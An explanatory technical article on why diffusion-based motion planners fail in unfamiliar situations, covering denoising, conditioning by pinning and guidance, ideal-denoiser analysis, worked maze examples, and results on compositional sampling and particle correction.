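# Out-of-distribution failure of diffusion planners: causes, tests and remedies

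## How a diffusion planner works and what counts as unfamiliar

A motion planner takes a description of a situation, such as a robot's current position and its goal, and returns a sequence of future states and actions that leads from one to the other. Traditional planners have two parts, a model of the robot's dynamics and a search or optimisation routine that uses it. A model learned from data contains errors, which the optimiser tends to exploit. A diffusion planner merges the two parts into one generative model. Its network is trained on recorded trajectories, and it produces a new trajectory by starting from random numbers and repeatedly removing noise from them.

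*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022) started this line of work by introducing Diffuser. Janner and colleagues wanted the learned model to do as much of the trajectory optimisation as possible, so that sampling from it would be almost the same as planning. The quality of the plan therefore depends heavily on the recorded trajectories used for training. A situation is out of distribution when it has little or no probability under the process that produced those recordings. A diffusion planner still returns a complete trajectory in such a situation, but the trajectory may run through a wall or follow a feasible route to the wrong place.

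### A trajectory as an array

A trajectory is a sequence of states, often with actions, over a fixed number of time steps; that number is its horizon. Lee and Choi (2025), in *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners*, write it in the usual way, as an array with one column per time step:

$$\tau = \begin{bmatrix} s_1 & s_2 & \dots & s_T \\ a_1 & a_2 & \dots & a_T \end{bmatrix}$$

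For a ball rolling around a flat maze, the state has four numbers (two for position, two for velocity) and the action has two, the forces that push the ball. Over 100 time steps, the array holds 600 numbers. The planner treats them as a single object, much as an image model treats a picture, and revises all of them at every denoising step. A model that predicts one time step after another feeds its own mistakes into its next prediction, and Lee and Choi list avoiding this build-up of errors among the main attractions of diffusion planners. However, no equation ties column 51 to column 50, so they fit together only as far as the network has learned from the recordings how neighbouring columns relate.

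Some planners generate only states. Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, left actions out of their planner, Decision Diffuser, because actions are sometimes discrete and joint torques change too abruptly to model well. A second network, the inverse dynamics model, takes two consecutive states and outputs an action that should lead from the first to the second. It outputs an action even when no action can connect them.

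### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, worked out the recipe for images, and planners took it over with few changes. Noise goes in over many small steps, with a variance $\beta_s$ at step $s$. Because Gaussian noise on top of Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, one can jump straight from the clean trajectory $\tau^0$ to its noisy version at any step $i$:

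$$\tau^i = \sqrt{\alpha_i}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_i}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha_i = \prod_{s=1}^{i}(1-\beta_s)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an array of independent standard normal numbers, the same size as the trajectory. The superscript counts noise steps, not time steps within the trajectory. Ho and colleagues, who write $\bar\alpha$ for what the planning papers call $\alpha$, used 1,000 noise steps, with $\beta$ rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule, the trajectory and the noise have about equal weight a quarter of the way through. By the end, the trajectory's coefficient is about 0.006, so almost none of it remains.

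The denoiser, written $\epsilon_\theta$, is a network that receives the noisy trajectory and the step number and estimates the noise. To train it, one picks a recorded trajectory and a random step, mixes in fresh noise with the formula above, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of its estimate:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{i,\epsilon,\tau^0}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\|^2\,\right]$$

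This loss is an average over noisy copies of the recordings. It has no term for walls or physics, and it barely constrains the network's output for inputs that are rare among those copies.

An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean trajectory. Tweedie's formula, a statistical result about Gaussian noise, gives the average of all the clean trajectories that could lie behind a noisy one, weighted by how probable each is:

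$$\mathbb{E}[\tau^0 \mid \tau^i] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_i}}\left(\tau^i + (1-\alpha_i)\nabla \log p(\tau^i)\right) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_i}}\left(\tau^i - \sqrt{1-\alpha_i}\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\right)$$

The gradient in the middle is the score, the direction in which noisy data become more probable. The score is roughly $-\epsilon_\theta/\sqrt{1-\alpha_i}$, so the denoiser estimates it up to a scale factor.

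Suppose one entry of the array is an x-coordinate whose clean value is 1.0, at a step where $\alpha_i = 0.64$. Then $\sqrt{\alpha_i} = 0.8$ and $\sqrt{1 - \alpha_i} = 0.6$. If the noise is 0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. If the denoiser predicts 0.4 for the noise, the estimated clean value is (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.8 = 1.075, so an error of 0.1 in the noise becomes an error of 0.075 in the position. At a much noisier step, with $\alpha_i = 0.04$, the same error in the noise would move the estimate by about 0.49. Denoising starts at the noisiest steps, so early estimates of the clean trajectory are rough even with a good network.

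The estimated clean trajectories can also be infeasible when the network is perfect. Suppose an obstacle is at 0, and half of the recordings pass it at +1 and half at −1. At $\alpha_i = 0.04$, a noisy value of 0.2 gives very little information about which side the trajectory took, so the correct average is about 0.04, inside the obstacle. At $\alpha_i = 0.64$, a noisy value of 0.9 makes the +1 side very likely, and the average is about 0.96. Any method that inspects or corrects the estimated clean trajectory partway through sampling faces this problem.

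Sampling runs the process backwards. It starts from an array of pure noise and applies the following step from the last noise level down to the first:

$$\tau^{i-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_i}}\left(\tau^i - \frac{\beta_i}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_i}}\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\right) + \sigma_i z$$

The term $\sigma_i z$ adds a little fresh noise at every step except the last. Each step is small. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, $\alpha$ passes 0.64 around step 207, where $\beta$ is about 0.004. There, the coordinate from the example moves from 1.1000 to about 1.0995, and then receives fresh noise with a standard deviation of roughly 0.065. Turning noise into a path takes hundreds of these steps, all consistent with one another. Some planners then execute the whole plan, while others execute only its first action, observe the new state and plan again. Open-loop evaluation means judging a plan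 as generated, and closed-loop evaluation means judging what happens when the system acts on it and replans.

### Imposing a start, a goal or a preference

The sampler described so far produces a trajectory that resembles the recordings. To be useful, the trajectory must also fit a context, such as a start, a goal, a scene, an observation or a target return (the sum of rewards along the trajectory). There are three common ways to impose this context.

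The simplest method is pinning. At each denoising step, the planner overwrites the first state in the array with the robot's actual state and, if there is a goal, the last state with the goal. Image researchers call this inpainting, because the model fills in the region between known pixels. Pinning needs no extra training, but it guarantees only the overwritten states. If the denoiser fails to make the neighbouring states consistent with them, the plan contains a jump that no robot could make.

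The second way shifts each denoising step along a learned gradient. The aim is to sample from a reweighted distribution, $\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\exp(J(\tau))$, where $p$ is the distribution the model learned and $J$ is the return. Diffuser trains a separate network to predict the return from a noisy trajectory, then shifts the mean of each denoising step by $\omega\,\Sigma^i g$, where $g$ is the gradient of that prediction, $\Sigma^i$ is the variance of the step and $\omega$ is a strength that the user sets. This is called classifier guidance because it came from image generation, where the extra network was a classifier. The gradient only approximates the one needed to sample from the reweighted distribution.

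Guidance would have limits even with an exact gradient. Suppose 99.9% of the plans the model generates take route A and 0.1% take route B, and B's return is higher by 5. Reweighting multiplies the ratio of B to A by $e^5$, about 148, which raises B to only 13% of the total. B needs an advantage of about 6.9 to become as likely as A. Guidance can make routes that are rare in the recordings more likely, but rarer routes need a larger advantage in return, and a route with probability zero stays at zero.

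Ajay and colleagues use classifier-free guidance instead. Their denoiser receives the context $y$ as an input during training, and also learns to work with a blank in its place, $\varnothing$. At planning time they combine the two outputs:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing, i) + \omega\left(\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, y, i) - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing, i)\right)$$

With $\omega = 1$, this is the output for the context. Larger values extrapolate beyond it. For example, if the network outputs 0.2 for the blank and 0.5 for the context, $\omega = 2$ gives 0.8, which the network did not output for either. To get good behaviour, they scale all returns in the data to between 0 and 1 and condition on 1. They also reduce the random noise during sampling, which favours the most probable trajectories.

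Ajay and colleagues write that their method avoids the risk of distribution shift because it fits the data by maximum likelihood. This is true of one problem in offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed set of recordings), where a policy drifts away from the data as training improves it. But maximum likelihood gives no guarantee about the network's output when a user supplies a context that the recordings never paired with any trajectory, since that input is outside the training set.

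### Planners and policies

A diffusion policy is closely related to a diffusion planner and generates a short sequence of actions from the current observation. The robot executes the sequence, takes a new observation and generates the next sequence. The best-known example is the system in *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which denoises robot actions conditioned on camera images and beat earlier methods by 46.9% on average across 15 manipulation tasks. *Crossway Diffusion* (2023) explains that the output leaves out future observations because images have too many dimensions to generate along with the actions.

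Sources differ on where to separate policies from planners. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) classes single actions as policy outputs, and both action sequences and trajectories as planning outputs. For studying failure, it is probably more useful to ask whether the output contains states. One can compare planned states with a map before the robot moves, but a sequence of actions must first be run through a simulator or a dynamics model. Flow matching, the survey's subject, is a newer technique that replaces the random denoising chain with a deterministic path from noise to data and usually needs fewer network evaluations. It learns from the same kind of recordings, so questions about what they cover apply to it as well.

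### The data manifold

Almost no way of filling an array with 600 numbers describes a ball rolling through a maze. The ball's physics determines each state from the previous state and action, so the first state and the 100 actions, 204 numbers in total, determine the whole trajectory. If the recordings come from a controller that heads for one waypoint after another, even fewer numbers are needed to describe them. Valid trajectories lie near a lower-dimensional set called the data manifold.

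Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, assume that clean trajectories lie on a $k$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional space of arrays, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. A subspace is flat, so it contains the average of any two of its points. Real sets of trajectories are not flat. For example, a trajectory can safely pass a block on the left or the right, but the average of the two hits the block. The assumption can therefore hold at best locally, near one trajectory, which is how Lee and Choi use it in practice.

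Walls rule out some trajectories that obey the equations of motion at every step. They remove regions from the set of valid trajectories but don't lower its dimension. The recordings also omit many trajectories that would have worked. Distance from the recordings is therefore an imperfect sign of trouble, because a plan can be close to them and still clip a corner, or far from them and still work.

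### Five kinds of unfamiliarity

"Out of distribution" covers situations that differ a lot in how hard they are and in what would help.

- Familiar states in a new start-goal pairing. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, illustrate this with recordings that run from A to B and from B to C, and a task that runs from A to C. Every state and every transition is in the data, but the whole trajectory is not. Producing it by joining parts of different recordings is called stitching. The same thing happens in manipulation, where Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, give the example of a robot that has only ever moved one object per recording and now has to move two.
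- New states. The start lies in a corridor that no recording entered, or a cup stands on a shelf higher than any in the data. There are no parts to join here, and the planner has to extrapolate.
- A longer horizon. Lee and Choi, in their stitching paper, observe that the horizon over which a planner works well depends on the longest trajectory in its training data. Diffuser's network slides along the time axis, so it will accept a longer array of noise and return a longer plan. Whether that plan hangs together over its full length is another question, because training never included an example of that length. In the largest OGBench maze a simulated humanoid may need 3,000 time steps.
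- A new scene or observation. In the standard maze tasks the array holds positions, velocities and forces, and no walls. The planner's only information about the map is where the recorded trajectories went. If someone adds a wall, nothing in the planner's input changes, and neither does the plan. Planners that do receive the scene as an input face a different version of the problem, in which the input changes to something the network has never processed.
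- A new cost at planning time. One appeal of Diffuser was that a user could add a reward or a penalty after training, say for passing close to a person. The states may all be familiar. The trouble starts if the trajectories with low cost are ones that the model considers very improbable, as with route B above.

These kinds overlap, and experiments rarely isolate one of them. An unfamiliar context also doesn't always lead to failure. Ajay and colleagues trained a planner on recordings of a robot with simple linear dynamics. Each recording ended inside a large circle or outside a smaller one at its centre. Given both constraints, the planner produced trajectories that ended in the ring between the circles. This was an easy case, since it was two-dimensional and many recordings already satisfied both constraints, but it shows that some new combinations are harmless.

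### Two ways for a plan to be bad

An infeasible plan is one the real system could not carry out, because it violates the system's dynamics or hits something. Lee and Choi's projection paper shows a typical example in a maze, where a high-level planner proposes intermediate goals on a line straight through the walls and the low-level planner can't follow them. A plan can also be feasible but wrong for the context, so the robot could execute it but would arrive at the wrong place or pick up the wrong object. Such a plan is often a familiar motion from the recordings.

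Infeasible plans and feasible but wrong plans require different tests. A collision checker or simulator will detect an infeasible plan without any information about the task, but it will pass a feasible plan that is wrong for the context. So will a test of how closely the plan resembles the training data. Only comparing the plan with what the context required will reveal the error.

Which of the two failures occurs probably depends on how the planner imposes the context. If the planner pins the goal, the array must end there, and a denoiser that can't connect the start to the goal will tend to leave a jump or a line through a wall. If the planner receives the goal only as a network input, an unfamiliar goal may have little effect on the output, and the planner can produce a smooth route to a goal that was common in training.

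### The benchmarks and their scores

Much of the evidence on navigation comes from three sets of tasks. In Maze2D, part of D4RL, a planner moves a ball through one of three mazes to a fixed goal. The dataset contains recordings of a hand-designed controller moving the ball to one random goal after another. Fu and colleagues scale the score so that random actions get 0 and the controller gets 100. A planner scores above 100 if it collects more reward than the controller did.

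AntMaze, also from D4RL, replaces the ball with a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints and gives a reward only for reaching the goal. A score of 100 represents the estimated maximum, so scores are roughly the percentage of successful runs.

OGBench adds larger mazes and robot-arm tasks with cubes, drawers and button puzzles. It offers several datasets for the same maze, including a "stitch" set whose trajectories span at most four maze cells. Its score is the percentage of successful runs, averaged over five preset start-goal pairs per task.

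An average of 80% over five pairs could mean that four pairs always work and one never does. Researchers also disagree about what the older tasks measure. Fu and colleagues designed Maze2D as a simple test of stitching, while Park and colleagues argue that the D4RL mazes don't challenge it. Park and colleagues seem to be right, at least about Maze2D, because its recordings show movement between random goals and, by Fu and colleagues' own account, cover most of the maze thoroughly. A high score on Maze2D is therefore little evidence that a planner can handle unfamiliar situations.

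Results from Lee and Choi's two papers give a rough idea of how much this matters. Diffuser scores 123 on the large Maze2D maze. Hierarchical Diffuser, a two-level version that plans intermediate goals first, was trained on the "stitch" recordings and steers a point through an OGBench maze with the same layout in 17% of runs. It never succeeds in the giant maze. The first two results aren't directly comparable because the planners and scales differ, but the layout is the same and the most obvious change is in the recordings.

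## Why denoising fails far from the training data

The ideal denoiser is the one with the lowest possible training loss. For a finite set of recordings, it can be written as a formula without training a network. It makes no estimation errors on the recordings, so any bad plan it produces comes from gaps in the recordings or from how the sampler uses it. Trained networks add their own errors, which tend to be largest where recordings are scarce.

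### The ideal denoiser

Write $a = \sqrt{\alpha_i}$ for the scale of the clean trajectory at some noise step and $v = 1 - a^2$ for the variance of the noise. Given $N$ training trajectories $\tau_{(1)}, \dots, \tau_{(N)}$, the ideal denoiser turns a noisy trajectory $\tau^i$ into a weighted average of them:

$$D(\tau^i) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\,\tau_{(n)}, \qquad w_n = \frac{\exp\left(-\|\tau^i - a\,\tau_{(n)}\|^2 / 2v\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}\exp\left(-\|\tau^i - a\,\tau_{(l)}\|^2 / 2v\right)}$$

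The weights are positive, add up to 1 and fall off exponentially with squared distance, so they form a softmax. This weighted average is the one Tweedie's formula gives if the noisy trajectory could only have come from adding noise to one of the recordings.

At high noise, all the weights are similar, so the output is close to the average of the whole dataset. As the noise falls, one weight approaches 1 and the output approaches a single recording. A sampler that used the ideal denoiser without pinning or guidance would therefore always finish on a copy of one recording and could never stitch two together.

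### Two corridors and a wall

In a simple example, two corridors run side by side with a wall between them. A trajectory has three time steps. At each step, one number gives the position across the corridors, which is −1 in the left corridor, 0 inside the wall and 1 in the right corridor. The training data contain two trajectories, (−1, −1, −1) and (1, 1, 1). The task is to start in the left corridor and finish in the right one.

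Pinning overwrites the first entry with −1 and the last with 1, so the denoiser receives (−1, $m$, 1) for some noisy middle value $m$. The squared distances to the two scaled recordings are:

- left: $(1-a)^2 + (m+a)^2 + (1+a)^2$
- right: $(1+a)^2 + (m-a)^2 + (1-a)^2$

The two ends add the same amount to both distances, so they cancel, and only $m$ affects the weights. The estimated middle point works out as

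$$\hat{x}_2 = \tanh\left(\frac{a\,m}{v}\right)$$

For $m = 0.5$, the estimate is about 0.05 at $a = 0.1$, 0.32 at $a = 0.5$ and 0.98 at $a = 0.9$. It is inside the wall early in sampling and later settles in the right-hand corridor. The finished plan is close to (−1, 1, 1), or to (−1, −1, 1) if $m$ went negative. Both plans jump through the wall in one time step.

Some samplers overwrite the ends with noisy copies of −1 and 1 instead of the clean values. The ends then cancel only on average, but the result is the same kind of jump.

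A larger network or longer training could not fix this, because the example already uses the ideal denoiser instead of a trained network. Each recording stays in one corridor, so the ideal denoiser always gives all three time steps the same position. At $a = 0.9$ its estimate is (0.98, 0.98, 0.98), which puts the start in the wrong corridor. The next pin overwrites the start again but doesn't move the middle.

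Suppose the wall has a doorway and a third recorded trajectory, (−1, 0, 1), goes through it. At $a = 0.9$ and $m = 0.5$, this recording gets about 10,000 times the weight of the next best, and the estimated middle moves to the doorway. At $a = 0.1$, it gets only about 1.2 times the weight, so the noise has to fall considerably before this recording clearly outweighs the others.

The example also shows how the other kind of failure from the previous section can arise. If the start and goal only adjusted the weights, with no pinning, the two recordings would get equal weight, since each matches one end and misses the other by the same amount. The sampler would then return one of the corridor trajectories unchanged. That plan would be feasible but would start or finish in the wrong place.

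### A working planner without a network

*Behavioral Score Diffusion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner built on this kind of average. Its denoiser has no learned parameters. It stores 1,000 trajectories per vehicle and gives more weight to those that start near the vehicle's position, end near the goal and earned a high reward. At each denoising step, the planner also draws 20,000 candidates from this weighted library, checks them for collisions and favours those with high reward.

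On a simulated parking task with four vehicles, mostly tractors with trailers, this planner reached 98.5% of the average reward of a planner that had the exact equations of motion. Retrieving the nearest stored trajectory, with no denoising, reached 75.0%. The stored trajectories covered the test conditions fairly well, because Li and colleagues generated them by running the planner that had the equations of motion from random starts on the same kind of parking task.

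They also give an error bound that shows where coverage enters. Part of the expected squared error at a query $z$ (the noisy trajectory together with the start and goal) is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N\,h^{d_z}\,p(z)}$$

where $N$ is the number of recordings, $h$ is the width of the weighting function, $d_z$ is the number of dimensions of the query and $p(z)$ is the density of the data there. If the density halves, this part of the error doubles. The proof assumes that the density stays above some positive minimum, so it guarantees nothing for start-goal pairs that the recordings never come near.

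The bound also implies that with about 130 dimensions, as in the parking task, halving the error would take roughly 12 billion times as many recordings. Li and colleagues attribute the much better results in practice to the low dimension of the data manifold and to the selection step. For the two most complex vehicles, though, they found that very poor results were more common when the start was far from the stored trajectories.

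### Pinning is only approximate

Even when the recordings cover the required start and goal, pinning does not sample correctly from the trajectories that connect them. In *Diffusion-free Score Matching for Exact Conditional Sampling*, Wedenig and Peharz (2026) tested pinning on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. They fixed one coordinate at 1.75 and compared samples of the other coordinate with the diffusion model's true conditional distribution, which they obtained by rejection sampling. Pinning, gradient guidance and a method that runs many weighted samples in parallel all gave distributions substantially different from the true one.

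At each noise level, a correct sampler requires the score of the noisy free entries given the clean values of the fixed ones. The denoiser gives the score of an array in which every entry is noisy, and overwriting the fixed entries doesn't convert that into the conditional score.

A second difficulty is that the network's input can mix clean and noisy entries. Wedenig and Peharz propose DISCO, a model that learns a single score instead of one for each noise level. In high dimensions, its network failed to generalise to such mixed arrays because it had not been trained on them. They fixed this by adding partly clean arrays to the training. A planner that pins clean states at the ends of a noisy plan produces the same mixture, so it probably also needs training on plans with clean ends, although their finding concerns DISCO and not a planner.

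### Where the training signal is

A network that matched the ideal denoiser everywhere would only reproduce its training data. Real diffusion models produce new samples, so they must depart from the ideal denoiser somewhere. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) identifies where they do so.

Their argument starts from a fact about random noise in many dimensions, which is that its length hardly varies. For an array of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, the length is close to $\sqrt{d}$. The maze trajectory from the previous section has 600 numbers, so its noise has a length of about 24.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Noisy copies of one recording therefore lie in a thin spherical shell, centred on $a\,\tau_{(n)}$, with radius

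$$\sqrt{v}\,\sqrt{d}$$

Song and colleagues call the shells around all the training points the supervision region and everything else the extrapolation region. Their printed formula for the shells' thickness is too loose to show that the shells are thin. To cover 99% of the noise, it allows deviations of more than twice the radius. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a tighter bound. By this bound, at least 98.6% of noisy copies lie between 22.1 and 26.8 times $\sqrt{v}$ from the centre for 600 numbers. In three dimensions the noisy copies don't form a thin shell, so the two-corridor example can't show this effect.

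When the shells don't overlap, one recording has nearly all the weight inside each shell, and the correct output is that recording. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Song and colleagues found almost no overlap over the lower 80% of their noise scale.

There is almost no training signal outside the shells. Dodson and colleagues prove that if training uses only separate shells, infinitely many denoisers reach the lowest possible loss. These denoisers give the same outputs on the shells but can differ in any way elsewhere, so the network's architecture and the details of training determine what it outputs there.

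To find out where sampling takes place, Song and colleagues measured the distance from a partly denoised sample to each training point, relative to the radius of the shell:

$$r_n = \frac{\|\tau^i - a\,\tau_{(n)}\|}{\sqrt{v\,d}}$$

Let $r_\star$ be the value closest to 1 over all training points. If $r_\star$ is near 1, the sample is on some shell. For noisy training images, $r_\star$ stayed near 1, as it should. When a large model trained on ImageNet generated new images, $r_\star$ rose above 1 within the first few steps, so most of the sampling took place where the model had effectively had no training signal.

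Two further experiments support this account. In the first, Song and colleagues compared networks of four sizes. Larger networks matched the ideal denoiser more closely on the shells but less closely along the sampler's path. In the second, they added noise to training images and used the largest network to remove it, which recovered the original image over the lower 80% of the noise scale. The same network can therefore reproduce a training image from its noisy copy and still generate new images from pure noise.

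### Extrapolation is also how good samples arise

Leaving the shells does not by itself make a sampler fail, since the image models in these experiments leave them and work well. Song and colleagues tested the effect of the training region directly. They kept the ideal denoiser for 100,000 images as the training target but trained the network on noisy copies of a larger set, so that the target applied over a wider region. Networks trained on the narrow region produced new images, while those trained on the wider region increasingly copied the 100,000 images.

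They also ran a small test where the true score was known, using 100 training points from a Gaussian in 20 dimensions. On the shells, the network converged to the ideal denoiser for those 100 points. Across the whole space, it moved towards the score of the true Gaussian, so its extrapolation was more accurate than the training target. However, a Gaussian has about the simplest score possible, and extrapolating well is much harder in a maze with walls.

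A short calculation shows why $r_\star$ can't separate good plans from bad ones. Suppose the sampler is heading for a new trajectory whose root-mean-square difference from the nearest recording is $\delta$ per number. Since the remaining noise is unrelated to that difference, the squared distances add, and

$$r_\star \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{a^2\,\delta^2}{v}}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, this is 1.005 when $v = 0.5$, 1.41 when $v = 0.01$ and about 10 at the last step of the usual noise schedule. The formula does not include the walls, so a safe new route and a route through a wall have the same $r_\star$ if they are equally far from the recordings.

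Extrapolation also affects classifier-free guidance. Song and colleagues calculated how much the outputs with and without a context should differ on noisy training images, and found that the difference should be close to zero at most noise levels. During sampling, however, the network's two outputs differed greatly. The guidance therefore seems to work mainly by amplifying an extrapolated difference. In a planner with a guidance strength of 2, any error in that difference is also doubled.

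Dodson and colleagues looked at which noise levels decide whether a model copies or produces something new. They trained one network on 1,000 small images and another on 50,000. The first copied a training image in 92.2% of its samples and the second in none. They then swapped the networks for part of the sampling process:

- When the 50,000-image network took over at medium noise, copying by the first model fell from 92.2% to zero.
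- The opposite swap at medium noise raised copying by the second model from zero to 92.2%.
- Swaps at high or low noise made almost no difference.

At high noise, the shells are large enough to cover noisy versions of images outside the training set, and the correct output is close to a simple linear function. At low noise, the sample has mostly taken shape. In the two-corridor example, the estimate is similarly unsettled at $a = 0.1$ and settled at $a = 0.9$. If planners resemble image models here, a plan either falls back on a recorded motion or departs from it midway through sampling. Diffusion policies that replay memorised action sequences may be falling back in this way.

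### Sampling error and score-estimation error

Wrong plans can come from a sampler that misuses correct scores or from scores that are wrong in the first place. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, separate the two with the triangle inequality. Let $P_\star$ be the distribution one wants, $P_\theta$ the distribution implied by the learned model and $\tilde P$ the distribution that the sampler actually produces. For any distance $d$ between distributions,

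$$d(\tilde P, P_\star) \;\le\; \underbrace{d(\tilde P, P_\theta)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{d(P_\theta, P_\star)}_{\text{score-estimation error}}$$

The two-corridor example, with a doorway that no recording uses, has both errors. Pinning makes the sampler produce a plan that has zero probability under the recorded distribution, which is a sampling error. That distribution also lacks the route through the doorway, so even a perfect sampler would not produce it.

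Soiffer and colleagues studied combinations of conditions. Take a base distribution $P_0$ and two others, $P_1$ and $P_2$, each of which changes one thing about it. The target has both changes:

$$P_\star(x) \propto \frac{P_1(x)\,P_2(x)}{P_0(x)}$$

Ajay and colleagues combined their two circle constraints in essentially this way and had many recordings that satisfied both. Soiffer and colleagues also examined what happens when almost no training data satisfy both constraints.

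Without noise, the score of the target is $S_1 + S_2 - S_0$. Samplers usually apply the same sum at every noise level, but it is generally wrong once noise is added, because multiplying noisy distributions gives a different result from adding noise to their product. Feynman-Kac correction reduces the resulting sampling error by running $K$ samples, or particles, in parallel. Each particle has a weight that accounts for the discrepancy, and at every step the method duplicates particles with high weights and discards those with low ones. With $K = 1$, the method has only one particle to choose from, so it corrects nothing.

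The simplest test by Soiffer and colleagues uses Gaussians in two dimensions. $P_0$ has variance 1 in both directions. $P_1$ has variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and $P_2$ is the reverse. The target has variance 10 in both directions. They call this case factorized, because each condition changes a separate coordinate. In factorized cases, the simple sum of exact scores is correct at every noise level.

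The target is nevertheless out of distribution. About 12% of its samples have both coordinates more than 3 away from zero, compared with about 0.09% of samples from $P_1$ or $P_2$.

The table gives the sliced Wasserstein-2 distance between 5,000 generated points and 5,000 points from the target, averaged over 30 training runs. This distance measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other, averaged over many directions, so lower is better. The middle columns give the number of training samples.

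| Particles ($K$) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Exact scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no correction) | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 2.92 | 2.72 | 1.97 | 0.11 |
| 256 | 3.51 | 3.64 | 2.82 | 0.11 |

In the first row, a hundred times more data reduces the distance from 0.97 to 0.39, which is still about 3.5 times the distance with exact scores. Since the simple sum is correct here, nearly all of that gap comes from errors in estimating the scores.

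The distances in the first row are large partly because the target is wide. Soiffer and colleagues ran a matching in-distribution test in which the target had variance 1. With no correction, the distances were 0.35, 0.11 and 0.07 for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples, against 0.035 with exact scores. The out-of-distribution target is $\sqrt{10}$ times as wide, and this distance grows in proportion to width. Dividing the first row by $\sqrt{10}$ gives 0.31, 0.18 and 0.12, against 0.035 with exact scores. Relative to the target's width, the out-of-distribution error is therefore about 1.6 times the in-distribution error with 1,000 or 10,000 samples, and no larger with 100. The worst results are in the lower rows, which use the correction.

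### Why the correction made things worse

The correction changes each particle's weight at a rate

$$g = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\left(\|S_1\|^2 + \|S_2\|^2 - \|S_0\|^2 - \|S_1 + S_2 - S_0\|^2\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise at that point in sampling. Soiffer and colleagues prove that $g$ is exactly zero in the factorized case if the scores are exact.

We can check this at the point (3, 3) near the end of sampling, where $S_1 = (-0.3, -3)$, $S_2 = (-3, -0.3)$ and $S_0 = (-3, -3)$. The first three terms give $9.09 + 9.09 - 18 = 0.18$. The combined score $S_1 + S_2 - S_0$ is $(-0.3, -0.3)$, whose squared length is also 0.18, so $g = 0$.

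Suppose the network estimates $S_0$ as (−2.5, −3), an error of 0.5 in one number. The first three terms now total 2.93 and the last is 0.73, so the bracket becomes 2.2 and the particle gains weight only because of the network's error. Scores are least accurate where training data are rare, so the spurious weights are largest there. Resampling then duplicates the particles whose errors raise their weights the most, and adding particles increases the number of errors it selects from.

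The correction works with exact scores. In a non-factorized variant, increasing $K$ from 1 to 256 reduced the distance from 0.64 to 0.08. With scores learned from 10,000 samples, the same change raised the distance from 0.85 to 2.83. A sampling method that passes a test with exact scores may therefore fail with a trained network.

Score-estimation error isn't always the main source of error. With mixtures of Gaussians and a target far from the training data, the distance without correction was 3.96 for a network trained on 10,000 samples and 4.21 with exact scores, so almost all the error came from sampling. Correction with 16 particles reduced the learned model's distance to 2.17, but 256 particles raised it again to 2.67. With exact scores the distance kept falling, to 1.47, which suggests that the network's errors caused the increase.

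Soiffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in generated pictures of rooms, judging from example images. They trained a model mainly on empty rooms, rooms with a couch and rooms with a coffee table, then asked it for rooms with both objects. The couch and table never appeared together in the out-of-distribution case, and the rooms came out badly warped. When training included plenty of rooms with both objects, the correction produced such rooms successfully.

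From these results they conjecture that, in some settings of this kind, no technique applied only during sampling can efficiently produce the right distribution from a standard conditional diffusion model. The conjecture is unproved. Their theorems cover exact scores, and their experiments test only the simple sum and one type of correction. The experiments also leave out collision checkers and dynamics models, which planners can use during sampling. A sampler that uses one is better placed than those tested here because it has information about unfamiliar regions that isn't in the learned scores.

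### From images to trajectories

The formula for the ideal denoiser, the radius of the shells and the split into two errors hold for any array of numbers, including trajectories. The two-corridor failure also doesn't depend on anything specific to images. However, Song and colleagues and Dodson and colleagues made their measurements on images and simple Gaussians, and Soiffer and colleagues made theirs on Gaussians and pictures of rooms. The claims that a diffusion planner leaves its shells early and that score-estimation error causes most of its failures in a new maze are inferences from those results.

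Differences are likely because planners usually train on overlapping windows cut from long recordings, and windows that start one time step apart are nearly identical. If each of the 600 numbers changes by about 0.02 between them, the overlap measure that Song and colleagues used (0 for none, 1 for complete) is 0.97 at $v = 0.5$ and falls to about 0.05 only at $v = 0.01$. The shells would then merge into a continuous band along each recording for most of the sampling process. The theorem about separate shells would apply only near the end, and the training signal would include some averaging between neighbouring windows.

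The context also matters more for planning. In the image experiments, the sampler started from ordinary noise and a familiar class label. A planner in a new scene also starts from ordinary noise, but its context was never in the training data. The combination is therefore unfamiliar from the first step, yet $r_\star$ is still close to 1 because it does not account for the context. Pinning an unusual start would also barely affect $r_\star$ at first, since it changes only a few of the 600 numbers.

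Small errors also tend to matter more in planning than in image generation. A path slightly too close to a wall can end in a collision, while a picture is rarely spoiled by a slightly wrong texture.

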